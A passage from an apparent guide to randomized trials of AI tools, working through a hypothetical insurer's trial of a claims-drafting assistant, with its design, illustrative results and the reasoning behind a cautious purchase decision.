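| Time | Minutes spent drafting, checking and repairing, with unfinished claims included |
| Afterwards | One day of work without the assistant for both arms, a month later |
| Analysis | Every clerk counts in the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used the assistant |
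| Decision | Buy if the gain is clearly above the 1% that licences add to the wage bill, and the data rule out a rise in serious errors above the limit |

The audit covers 6,000 claims. At ten minutes each, it takes 1,000 hours, which is probably the largest extra cost of the trial.

The results might look like this:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, per claim | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
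| Checking and repair, per claim | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Other work, per claim | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Claims settled correctly | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Correctly settled claims per paid hour | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Claims with a serious error | 1.0% | 1.2% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that clerks draft letters in 40% less time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for a more careful claim, which the insurer could fill in: "Among claims clerks at this company, assignment to the AI assistant raised correctly settled claims per paid hour by an estimated 7% (95% interval 2% to 12%), compared with the usual software, over eight weeks. Applying this to other insurers, other kinds of claim or later versions of the assistant requires additional evidence."

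The gain passes the insurer's test because the whole interval is above 1%, but the result for serious errors fails. The estimated rise in serious errors is only 0.2 percentage points, but after allowing for similarities within teams, the interval runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 0.8. The insurer can't rule out a rise above its limit, so under its own plan it shouldn't yet buy the assistant for every clerk. It could audit more claims to narrow the interval, or run a second trial on small claims only, where a serious error costs less.
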